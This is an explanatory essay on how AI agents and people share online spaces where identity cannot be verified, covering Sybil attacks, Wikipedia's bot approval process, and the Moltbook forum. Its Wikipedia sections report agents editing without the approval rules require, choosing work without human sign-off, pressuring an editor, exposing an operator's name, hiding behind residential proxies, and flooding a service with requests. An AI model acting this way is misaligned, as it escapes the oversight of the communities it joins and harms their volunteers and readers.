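# How AI agents and people share spaces where nobody can verify who the others are

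## What participants cannot check about one another

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as posting, buying or running code, over many steps. People now run agents on forums, chat servers, code repositories and shopping sites that were designed for humans. In most of these places, participants cannot check whether another participant is human, who runs it, or whether it is the same party that used the name last week. Strangers dealt with one another online under invented names long before language models, but agents make the problem worse because one party can now easily produce many plausible strangers, and because a familiar name is weaker evidence of who or what is behind it.

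### Five questions about one reply

Suppose a woman posts on a forum for home solar owners that her inverter shuts down every day around noon. Four minutes later, an account called marlow_7 replies that a fan is failing, recommends a replacement from a particular shop, and offers to order it at a discount if she sends her address. Two more accounts say the same part fixed the same problem for them. She has reason to ask five things before she replies.

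1. Is this a person or a program? Either could have written the diagnosis.
2. Who is behind it? A retired electrician might recommend that shop, and so might the shop's advertising agency.
3. Is it the same party as before? The archive holds three years of sound advice from marlow_7, but the account may have changed hands last month.
4. How many of these accounts are one party? The two that agree may belong to two satisfied customers or to whoever runs marlow_7.
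5. What is it authorised to do? Even if the account does work for the shop, the shop may never have approved a discount.

When an agent may be using an account, asking who is behind it means asking about both the agent's operator and its principal. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If an advertising agency runs marlow_7 for the shop, the agency is the operator and the shop is the principal. Someone who runs an agent for her own errands is both. Some studies call the operator the "owner". *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" for the person who configures an agent and has administrative control over it, and distinguishes the owner from the provider, the company that supplies the language model.

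Verifying one fact about a participant leaves others unverified. A valid login is evidence that a person or program presented the right password, but not of who holds the password now or what the holder may promise on a shop's behalf. Learning that marlow_7 is a program would also leave much unknown. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that a person may know she is dealing with an AI system without knowing which one, and that user accounts separate the activities of different users but not those of the several systems one user may run. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three separate facts for a third party to verify: that the counterpart is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions for the action in hand. The third is a matter of delegation, a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent, and an agent with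 a genuine principal can still exceed that grant.

Agents often sign in as their users, for instance by driving the user's own browser, so the visit appears to come from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens that identify both the user who delegated the task and the agent performing it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the long passwords that programs use, so a log entry could have come from any of several agents. OAuth is the common standard for letting one program act in a user's account. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), even a properly issued OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across different sites or link helper agents to the agent that created them.

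Several proposals would let participants check more about one another through a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about its holder. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a credential that contains the agent's identifier and the user's, the task, the scope of the permission and its expiry date. The user passes a biometric check on her own device, and the software then signs the statement with her private key. It is unclear whether such schemes will work outside prototypes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

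### What changes when the counterpart is software

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people use to run a personal agent on their own computers or on rented servers. It connects a language model of the user's choice to chat services such as Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram, where the agent reads and sends messages through an account. A folder of plain-text files defines the agent's character, with separate files for its operating instructions, its persona, its name and some facts about the user. OpenClaw adds their contents to the model's prompt when a session begins. The model keeps nothing from earlier sessions, and the default instruction file, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, includes the lines: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." The agent therefore writes dated daily notes and a curated long-term memory file. The default rules reserve the memory file for private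 chats with the user, so the agent doesn't have it when talking to strangers in a group chat. A timer also starts the agent at intervals when nobody has written to it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain logins. The agent works through a short checklist each time, and if nothing needs attention, the software discards its reply. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

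Almost every part of an agent can change while its account name stays the same. The model is a setting in a configuration file, and editing a few lines can give the agent a new persona, new aims or a new name. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a user moves an agent to a different machine by cloning its folder. This doesn't delete the original, so two agents with the same memories can run side by side. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added shared sessions, which let one person hand a running agent's work to another person with the context intact. The agent may not have been set up by a person at all. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, lists an agent named Flux that came into being through a conversation with another agent, Ash.

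A person has one body, and passports, fingerprints and employment records all depend on that, even though people change and lend out passwords. Otsuka and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, whose prompts, personas and credentials can all be changed. They argue that nobody can limit an agent to one running copy without tying it to particular hardware. They also note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proof of what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do next. A good three-year record for marlow_7 would therefore be weaker evidence if the account belonged to an agent than if it belonged to an electrician, even if nobody had changed the agent's files.

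Questioning an agent does not show whether it is the original or a copy. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) observes that two copies can hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are. The paper proposes an authorised line of succession, in which only the designated successor may resume as the original and any other copy counts as a replica or a descendant. This gives the operator a clear rule, but it helps a stranger on a forum only if someone she trusts publishes the record of succession.

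Because agents are so easy to copy, it is also hard to say what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether the unit should be the model, the running instance, or a group of instances with the same goals, and notes that an instance may exist only for one small task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance a persistent identifier linked to its principal. An organisation can require this of the agents it deploys, but an open forum cannot require it of its visitors, and theory suggests that counting them is hard.

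### Why a forum cannot count its members unaided

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating many accounts. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, which showed that open systems cannot rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. Participants in his model know each other only through messages, with no direct physical link and no central body to vouch for anyone. The model's other assumptions favor honest participants, since messages always arrive and nobody can break the encryption.

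A participant can use the fingerprint of a cryptographic key as its name. Nobody else can forge that name, and the holder can prove repeatedly that it has the same key. These proofs are strong evidence that the same party is still using the name, provided the key has not been passed on or stolen. They do not show that two names belong to different parties, because one party can generate a thousand keys. Douceur reasons that two participants can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone.

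An obvious way to limit how many accounts one party can hold is to test computing power. The forum sends each new account a puzzle that a computer can solve only by trying many values, but whose solution anyone can check immediately. Suppose the slowest honest member needs ten minutes to solve one, and the forum allows ten. A party with r times that member's computing power can solve about r puzzles in that time, and so pass as about r parties. With 50 times the power, it gets 50 accounts. On a forum with 100 honest members, it then casts 50 of the 150 votes. Harder puzzles do not help. If the forum doubles both the difficulty and the time limit, the ratio is still 50 to 1, and if it doubles only the difficulty, it shuts out the slowest honest members.

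Even that ceiling holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Forums admit people as they arrive, and a computer that has solved one puzzle can start another. If each puzzle takes ten minutes, the slowest machine on the forum could open 144 accounts in a day and over a thousand in a week. Storage tests work somewhat better because the forum can keep asking for new excerpts of the data it told each account to hold. However, they are only useful if that data fills most of a participant's disk and stays there.

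Having members vouch for one another can also fail. Suppose the forum admits any newcomer whom five existing members recommend. Five colluding members, each with a single genuine account, can then admit as many invented accounts as they like, and the party with 50 accounts can do so without accomplices. Douceur also finds a subtler failure, which arises when honest members run their own tests at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members and the same rule applies. A party with one slow computer can use it to pass five members' tests with one account, then the next five members' tests with a second account, and so on through the membership. It ends up with 200 accounts, each recommended by five honest members.

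Resource tests and vouching would be enough if all participants had nearly equal resources, if the whole system tested every identity simultaneously, and if the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of colluders. Douceur regards these conditions as unrealistic for any large system. The alternative is a trusted body that certifies identities, and he notes that many systems rely on one implicitly. A service that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign them, and it may lose its protection when the rules for addresses change. Similarly, a forum that requires a phone number relies on phone companies to certify identities.

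Later work has mostly looked for ways to make extra identities harder to obtain. Some defences map who trusts whom and look for clusters of accounts with few ties to the honest part of the network. These methods depend on those ties being few, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work in which attacks at the edge of the network defeated some of them. *Identity Amortization* (2026) takes Douceur's limit as given and studies what it takes for a party to obtain one more identity. That is probably the more useful question for a forum, because the theorem is about guarantees, and a forum still benefits from a moderator who catches nine in ten false accounts.

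Agents reduce the effort needed to create false identities. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Human impostors were limited by time and energy because somebody had to write three years of posts for every invented member. A language model can write those posts. Proofs that an account belongs to a distinct human being do not work for agents, since *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an agent has no body to tie such a proof to and that copying its abilities costs almost nothing. The paper suggests using statements by operators or deposits of money instead, and finds no current standard that guarantees agents can be counted as distinct.

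### Tolerated co-presence and accountable pseudonyms

A community that cannot identify its visitors can still practise tolerated co-presence, which means letting them stay and act as long as their conduct keeps within set limits. City dwellers do this all day, passing strangers without asking their names. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described what happens when two strangers approach each other on a pavement. According to the summary in *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005), each glances openly and briefly at the other from a distance, lowers the eyes, and raises them again only when passing. Goffman called this civil inattention. Each stranger avoids showing distrust or recognition, since recognition might invite contact.

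The comparison with a pavement is limited, because people there can see that a passer-by is a person and a single individual, and can recognise the face of someone who passes every morning. Forum participants cannot tell any of this from an account name such as marlow_7. A forum that practises tolerated co-presence therefore has to rely more on limits to what accounts may do, such as caps on how often they may post or a rule that newcomers may only make changes that others can undo.

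Such limits control what a visitor does now, but a community needs some lasting link between acts to make anyone answer for past ones. People often confuse anonymity, pseudonymity and accountability. Under strict anonymity, no lasting name connects one act with the next. A pseudonym is a lasting name that is not tied to a legal identity. Accountability means that consequences can reach the party responsible for an act. A moderator can delete an anonymous post but cannot sanction whoever wrote it. If the writer uses a pseudonym, the moderator can ban it, and other members can attach a record of past conduct to it (a reputation system).

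Pseudonymity and accountability can thus coexist, but only if losing a name matters to its holder. If new names are easy to get, someone with a bad record can return under another one, which is called whitewashing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* credits the researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick with a solution that uses free pseudonyms the holder cannot replace, which standard cryptography can provide. Each member gets one name, the forum never learns the legal identity behind it, and a ban is final. An issuer must still refuse a second name to anyone who already has one, so the scheme needs the trusted body in Douceur's exception. That body can keep what it knows private and certify only that the holder is a real and distinct person, as a personhood credential does. It can also vouch for a checkable link from an agent's account to whoever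 answers for it, which is called principal binding. The woman with the faulty inverter would learn from the first that marlow_7 has a human holder with no second account, and from the second whom to pursue if the part never came. She would need a separate statement from the shop to know whether the discount was real.

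## Wikipedia's bots among pseudonymous editors

Programs called bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, alongside people who mostly do not know one another's names. Anyone can open an account under an invented name and start changing articles, and even influential editors often keep their legal names private. Most bots are simple scripts rather than AI agents, and they follow rules in their code to undo vandalism, add links or greet newcomers. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports that bots made about 15% of the edits across all language editions in 2014.

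On English Wikipedia, a person can edit an ordinary article without permission, but a bot needs permission, and somebody has to declare it and take responsibility for what it does.

### How a bot gets permission

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, a bot's operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. She opens a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and the bot's user page must prominently identify hers. She does not have to give her legal name. She has to answer questions on the wiki itself, not only by email (which could reveal who she is).

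She then files a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and where other editors agreed to the work. Each new task needs its own approval. A bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles, for example, may not start removing deleted files. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling or grammar, because no operator can foresee all the exceptions. If a bot takes orders from other editors, its operator must verify who gave each order and publish that user's name.

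A committee called the Bot Approvals Group handles the request. One of its members usually authorises a short trial, though the group can skip this for simple, uncontroversial tasks. During the trial, the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes while other editors comment. The group then decides whether the bot works and whether the community wants it, but does not simply count votes.

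Candidates for Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group go through a week of public discussion. The group once experimented with letting any suitably experienced editor join. According to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, the experiment ended after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke policy.

Once the group approves a task, a senior editor gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so that people can follow what other people are doing. Bots customarily need explicit permission to make more than twenty edits a minute, a limit that would allow 28,800 a day. Non-urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the results.

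Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval, edits outside its task or edits while logged out. For smaller problems, editors first contact the operator or use the stop button that many bots have on their user pages. The operator is responsible for repairing the damage. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw a bot's approval but has no authority over the operator personally. Complaints about an operator's conduct go through the same dispute procedures as complaints about any editor.

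Other editors therefore know far more about an approved bot than the solar forum's member could learn about marlow_7. The account name shows that it is a program, the user page shows who runs it, and the archived request shows what it may do. Editors still cannot tell whether the operator has sold her own account or uses other accounts under different names.

### Undoing an edit instead of checking the editor

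Wikipedia can let people edit without verifying who they are because its software keeps the earlier versions of every page and a public record of which account made each change and when. Anyone who dislikes a change can restore an earlier version, which editors call a revert. For example, if a new account changes a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1923, an editor who notices can check the cited source and restore the old date without knowing whether the newcomer was a vandal, a careless student or a program. Community advice encourages editors to make changes boldly, revert those they find unacceptable, and then discuss them.

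Wikipedia therefore relies on being able to undo edits instead of identifying editors. When a stranger makes a bad edit, the community has to notice and undo it, and the error can do harm in the meantime. The woman on the solar forum has no such protection, because she cannot take back her address once she has sent it. The edit history also gives each pseudonym a record that others can check, so an account with years of careful work can earn some trust without its holder revealing a name.

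Reviewing edits in place of verifying identity works less well as edits get faster. Wikipedia's stated reasons for regulating bots are that they can edit far faster than people, that each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and that a malfunction may cause severe disruption. Wikipedia therefore asks for a declared operator when mistakes could be made faster than people can undo them. It also requires people who edit like bots to stop if their rapid changes are full of errors that an attentive person would have avoided, whether or not a script was involved. This is an example of tolerated co-presence, since the rule limits conduct without settling who or what is editing.

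### Whether the bots fight

Researchers have used reverts to measure conflict because software can count them. Tsvetkova and colleagues collected all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, sorted the editors into humans, bots and vandals, and excluded the vandals. They counted a revert whenever one editor undid another's contribution by restoring an earlier version. For each pair of editors, they kept a running score that rose by one when the first reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. A steadily climbing score meant that the first editor kept undoing the second's work, while a score that hovered around zero meant that they were reverting each other.

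Over the ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 for humans. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Successive reverts between bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. Reverts between humans clustered around several intervals, the shortest of which was two minutes. Bots were also more likely than humans to revert each other in turn. Among English pairs with more than five reverts, 52% of bot pairs were in the two categories where reverts were more evenly split, against 42% of human pairs. The paper attributed the disagreements to people building bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other bot owners.

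Some of the paper's own figures support a milder interpretation. Bots made many more edits than people, but a smaller share of the bots' edits were reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. In 2013 many editions moved those links to Wikidata, a shared database, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed the conflict they had measured no longer occurred.

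Geiger and Halfaker's 2017 replication, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined why bots reverted each other's edits. They studied individual cases, reading what editors had written about the bots' work, and then wrote code that classified reverts by patterns in the edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each change. In English articles, 49% of the reverts between bots concerned links to other language editions and 45% repaired double redirects. Only 1.39% were identifiable fights between bots, and 1.07% were unclassified.

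Two Wikipedia bots can revert each other even when both are correctly fixing double redirects, which are redirects that lead to another redirect instead of an article. Suppose the title "NYC" redirects to an article called "New York", and editors rename that article "New York City". The old title now redirects to the new one, so a bot changes "NYC" to point straight to "New York City". If editors later change the article's name back, a second bot points "NYC" to "New York" again. This counts as a revert because it restores an earlier version of the "NYC" page.

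Geiger and Halfaker's main example is Addbot, which made 146,614 edits to English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013, about five a minute, to remove links that other bots had added. The links had become redundant because Wikidata now held them, but an analyst who counted only reverts would see an enormous attack. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had filed a request for approval on 14 February, his 32nd for that bot, and the Bot Approvals Group agreed within two days. He also sought approval from other language editions and kept a central page showing where the bot would run.

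The evidence favours Geiger and Halfaker. A count of reverts cannot distinguish a quarrel from maintenance, and when they sorted the reverts by purpose, nearly all were maintenance. Their method relies on summaries that bot operators write, and a note about routine link repair could conceal a real dispute over which link was correct. However, such disputes would have to be very common to support a picture of widespread fighting. Real fights did occur, and some lasted a long time, so *Even Good Bots Fight* was right to look for them. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) later explained that bots with conflicting instructions rarely meet but can revert each other indefinitely, because neither takes account of the other's experience or seniority.

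Addbot's public request also helped other editors interpret its behaviour, because it included the bot's operator and task. Without that information, they would have had to work out from the edits alone whether a program deleting thousands of links was vandalising Wikipedia or tidying it.

### When a bot can write the article

Text written by language models appeared on Wikipedia before AI agents did, mostly because people pasted in chatbots' answers. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a policy that lets editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual review period. By early March 2026 its rules also prohibited using a language model to write an article from scratch.

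The account TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, writing several new articles and editing others, mainly on AI safety and forecasting. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-generated and flagged it on 6 March. When they raised the matter, the account replied that it was an agent built on the Claude language model and OpenClaw. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. ForkLog reported that another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account because it was an unapproved bot.

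A few days later Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write there, and the agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. When an editor tried the string again, it no longer worked. The agent posted a complaint that accused the editor of incivility and harassment, cited the relevant Wikipedia rules, and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally on its behalf. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page. The accused editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the software behind the account between the two attempts.

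The agent later published blog posts about the episode. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, it conceded, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." According to the blog, the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it had chosen the articles and made the changes without human approval. The agent also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before the block, which does not fit The Wikipedian's dates. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identified the operator as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. He called the editors' response an overreaction and acknowledged that he might have suggested the blog posts.

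Later in March, editors replaced the rule against generating whole articles with a broader one. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026), and IBTimes UK gives the vote as 40 to 2. The new rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for basic copyedits to an editor's own writing and translations from other language editions (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). Reviewers are not supposed to rely on writing style alone. They should also consider the contributor's editing history and whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Enforcement still depends mostly on conduct because editors have no reliable test for who or what wrote a paragraph.

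The bot policy was enough to remove TomWikiAssist, but it is poorly suited to agents like it. An operator cannot describe a task precisely if the agent picks its own subjects. Writing an article also takes judgment throughout, and the policy bars unsupervised bots from even correcting spelling. Speed limits would not help much, since an agent can edit at a human pace. Several editors made this point in a long discussion that had begun in February, while others argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents.

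Fluent prose also makes new articles slower to review. A volunteer can still revert one in seconds, but may have to read every source it cites to decide whether it should be reverted. If that takes half an hour and an agent produces an article every ten minutes, three volunteers must work without a break to keep up with one account. Open-source maintainers face a similar imbalance.

Talk pages are also vulnerable because Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by discussion. The bot policy tells operators not to answer messages about a bot from the bot's own account, which keeps a responsible person in the conversation. TomWikiAssist answered for itself and named an operator. Editors could not tell at first whether the name was correct, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other editors' identities. An agent can invent an operator's name, which makes the name poor evidence of who is accountable,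 or breach the operator's privacy by disclosing it without permission. An operator with several such accounts could also make one opinion look like a consensus, although nobody has reported that TomWikiAssist's operator did so.

### What the arrangement depends on

TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it admitted to being an AI agent. On 19 March 2026, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Administrators blocked that account too, but editors still only suspected that it was an agent. Approval works only for operators who apply for it, and operators who want to avoid the rules have good reason to let their agents pass as pseudonymous people.

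Large companies can also fail to declare their agents. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits it believed OpenAI agents had made. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that nobody had sought approval for the edits. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, areas set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few were potentially malicious changes to a citation tool's settings, apparently meant to make it fetch data from other sites. English Wikipedia's policy allows a small number of sandbox tests without approval, so the changes to the tool are probably the more serious breach.

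The Foundation also attributed millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents, which editors could not revert as they can a change to a tool's settings. It said the requests may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not verified the connection to the outage. The Foundation had to conduct its own investigation to trace the activity, and its product and technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for sites like Wikipedia to identify.

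Bad edits are easy to undo, but somebody has to be watching for them. English Wikipedia has volunteers who check new articles, argue about the rules and review bot requests. Most open wikis have far fewer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents took over a largely dormant German wiki earlier in 2026.

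## Moltbook, a forum for agents that people could enter

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. People could only read, whereas on Wikipedia they can edit freely and bot operators must ask permission. The site resembled Reddit, with communities for different topics and a karma score that was meant to rise as other agents upvoted an account's posts. Within days, accounts had founded a mock religion named Crustafarianism, debated whether they were conscious and published manifestos against humanity. Nobody could be sure that agents had written these posts, though many readers took them as signs of what agents do when left to themselves.

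### Registration and the claim post

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw. To join, an operator gave the agent an instruction file that Moltbook published, and the agent sent a registration request to Moltbook's server. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a study of the site's first 40 days, reports that registration took one request and no login. The server then issued an API key, which allowed the agent to begin posting, according to Okta's *Agents run amok*. A person claimed the agent with an email address and a post on X, and Moltbook listed that person as the agent's owner.

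The claim post was a weak form of principal binding, because readers could see which X account had claimed an agent but not who held that account or who ran the agent. It also didn't show that the agent was a program. The server accepted any properly formatted request with a valid key, so a person could register an agent, copy its key and publish her own words under its name. The journalist Reece Rogers got in by copying commands from the agents' instructions. Moltbook didn't limit registrations either, and *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cybersecurity company Wiz, notes that anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple looping program.

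Moltbook soon limited how much agents could post and comment. From 31 January its instructions allowed each agent 100 comments a day, and from 8 February a new agent was supposed to make no more than 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average new agent's first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4 after the second change. However, average first-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the cap, so enforcement was probably patchy.

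### The exposed keys

On 31 January Wiz's researchers found a key to Moltbook's database in the code of its web pages. Sites can publish such keys safely if rules in the database limit what each visitor may see and change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave anyone full access to the database. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI system had written all of the site's code.

The database held API keys for about 1.5 million agents. An outsider could copy any agent's key and post as that agent, even if it was one of the best known. Outsiders could also edit agents' published posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing a live one. The exposed records included 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained API keys for other companies' services, such as OpenAI's.

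Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently. Moltbook then went offline temporarily and replaced every agent's API key. This locked out anyone using a copied key, but nobody could tell which earlier posts, votes or karma scores were genuine. While the flaw was open, an agent's name did not show that the same party was still using it.

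### How many people were behind the agents

Wiz also found about 17,000 owners in the database, or one for every 88 agents, and concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". It is hard to judge the size of these fleets from an average, though. Most of the registered agents never posted. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of the site's first two weeks, Ning Li of Tsinghua University counted 55,932 active accounts by 10 February. Since registration came before the claim post, many of the inactive agents may have had no listed owner, and a few people running loops could have created most of them.

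Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that Moltbook had no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had more than one agent. This does not follow, because one party can hold many X accounts. In their data, 71.1% of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no description, and the median account had no followers. Li found that 31% of the accounts active in the first ten days belonged to groups of three or more with nearly identical names, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". Some of these groups may be coincidences, since 125 accounts had names that were variations on "Gpt". Even so, a claim post can only limit a party to one agent per X account, which leaves X to deal with Sybil attacks.

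### Reading the gaps between posts

Li tried to work out which accounts ran by themselves. Moltbook instructed agents to check the site on a timer, at first every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person would prompt an agent at irregular times.

The method uses only the times of an account's posts. Li calculated the gaps between each account's consecutive posts and discarded gaps of less than a second as duplicates. Li then divided the standard deviation of the remaining gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from their mean, by that mean. The result, called the coefficient of variation, allows comparison between accounts that post at different rates. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero, as does one that posts exactly every eight. Li left out comments because agents can also reply as soon as someone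 mentions them.

Suppose the gaps between one account's posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours. The gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the squared differences average 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.63 hours. Dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.16. A second account has gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. Its mean gap is 5 hours and its standard deviation is about 5.54 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.11.

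Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, so the first account would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced. Only 9,838 accounts, 18% of the total, had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six subjects that had attracted press attention. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all scored above 1.0. The first to post a manifesto against humanity scored 0.88, in the unclear range, and Li could not classify the other two from their timing. Li classified none of these accounts as autonomous and concluded that people had driven the viral posts.

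### The outage as a test

Li did not already know who controlled any of the accounts, so Li needed another way to check the scores. The outage seemed to offer a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects two groups differently. Agents needed new keys after the restart, and Li expected accounts that people were actively using to return before those that people had left running. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had scores above 1.0, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li took this difference as confirmation of the scores.

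The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% comes from the first version of Li's paper, which used different rules, and the corresponding figure in the 12 February revision is 54.8%. Elsewhere in the revision, Li writes that agents on timers resumed before people did, which contradicts the main claim.

It is also unclear when the site was down. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. Li's introduction dates the shutdown to 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. But both Li and Zerhoudi et al. report activity on 2 February, when the site should have been down all day.

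A more basic problem is that the outage itself raises an account's score. An agent that posts every four hours whenever the site is up might have ten four-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap from the outage. Its mean gap is 8 hours and its standard deviation about 12.6, so it scores 1.58 and counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but not the gap from the outage. An account that posted before the outage and soon after it would therefore tend to score above 1.0, whoever controlled it.

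Li's figures for shorter periods partly support this explanation. The share of accounts that counted as autonomous was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the whole two weeks. But the outage cannot explain everything, since the share was only 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February.

### Why uneven timing does not reveal a person

An agent that checks the site on a regular timer may still post irregularly, because it can decide not to post after a check. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its checks, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its checks scores 0.71, which counts as unclear. An agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5.

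The timer also changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted on every check, with ten four-hour gaps followed by thirty half-hour gaps, would score 1.10 and count as human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

Other evidence confirms that programs can act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 accounts with the most posts and comments among those still running near the end of their study. Of these, 99 had coefficients above 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and one had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six agents that browse the web and found large differences in how evenly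 they sent requests to sites. Claude's timing was consistent, for instance, while ChatGPT's varied widely, though these gaps were within a browsing session rather than between posts.

Regular timing is no better as evidence that people are absent. An operator can write a manifesto herself and have a script publish a paragraph every four hours, and Li's method would classify the account as autonomous. She could just as easily make the script wait for random periods. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate the timer by scheduling their prompts, but argues that this would take away their flexibility. That loss would hardly matter to someone who has written everything in advance, though it may deter someone who wants to join a live argument.

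Li also chose the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.0. Li reports that moving them by 0.1 did not change the main patterns, but no known cases show that they separate agents from people. Larger changes to the method greatly affected the results. The first version of the paper required only three posts and covered ten days instead of fourteen. It classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

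The two versions also differ on the supporting evidence. In the first, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have an owner with no followers on X, and their posts contained more promotion and other signs that Li associated with human prompting. The abstract describes these signals as converging with the timing. In the revision, neither post content nor owner type had a statistically significant association with timing. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 for both. Li suggests that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, and the content measure was crude because it relied on matching phrases. But without agreement among the signals, the outage is the main support for the timing scores, so the 54.8% is best read as the share of accounts that posted unevenly.

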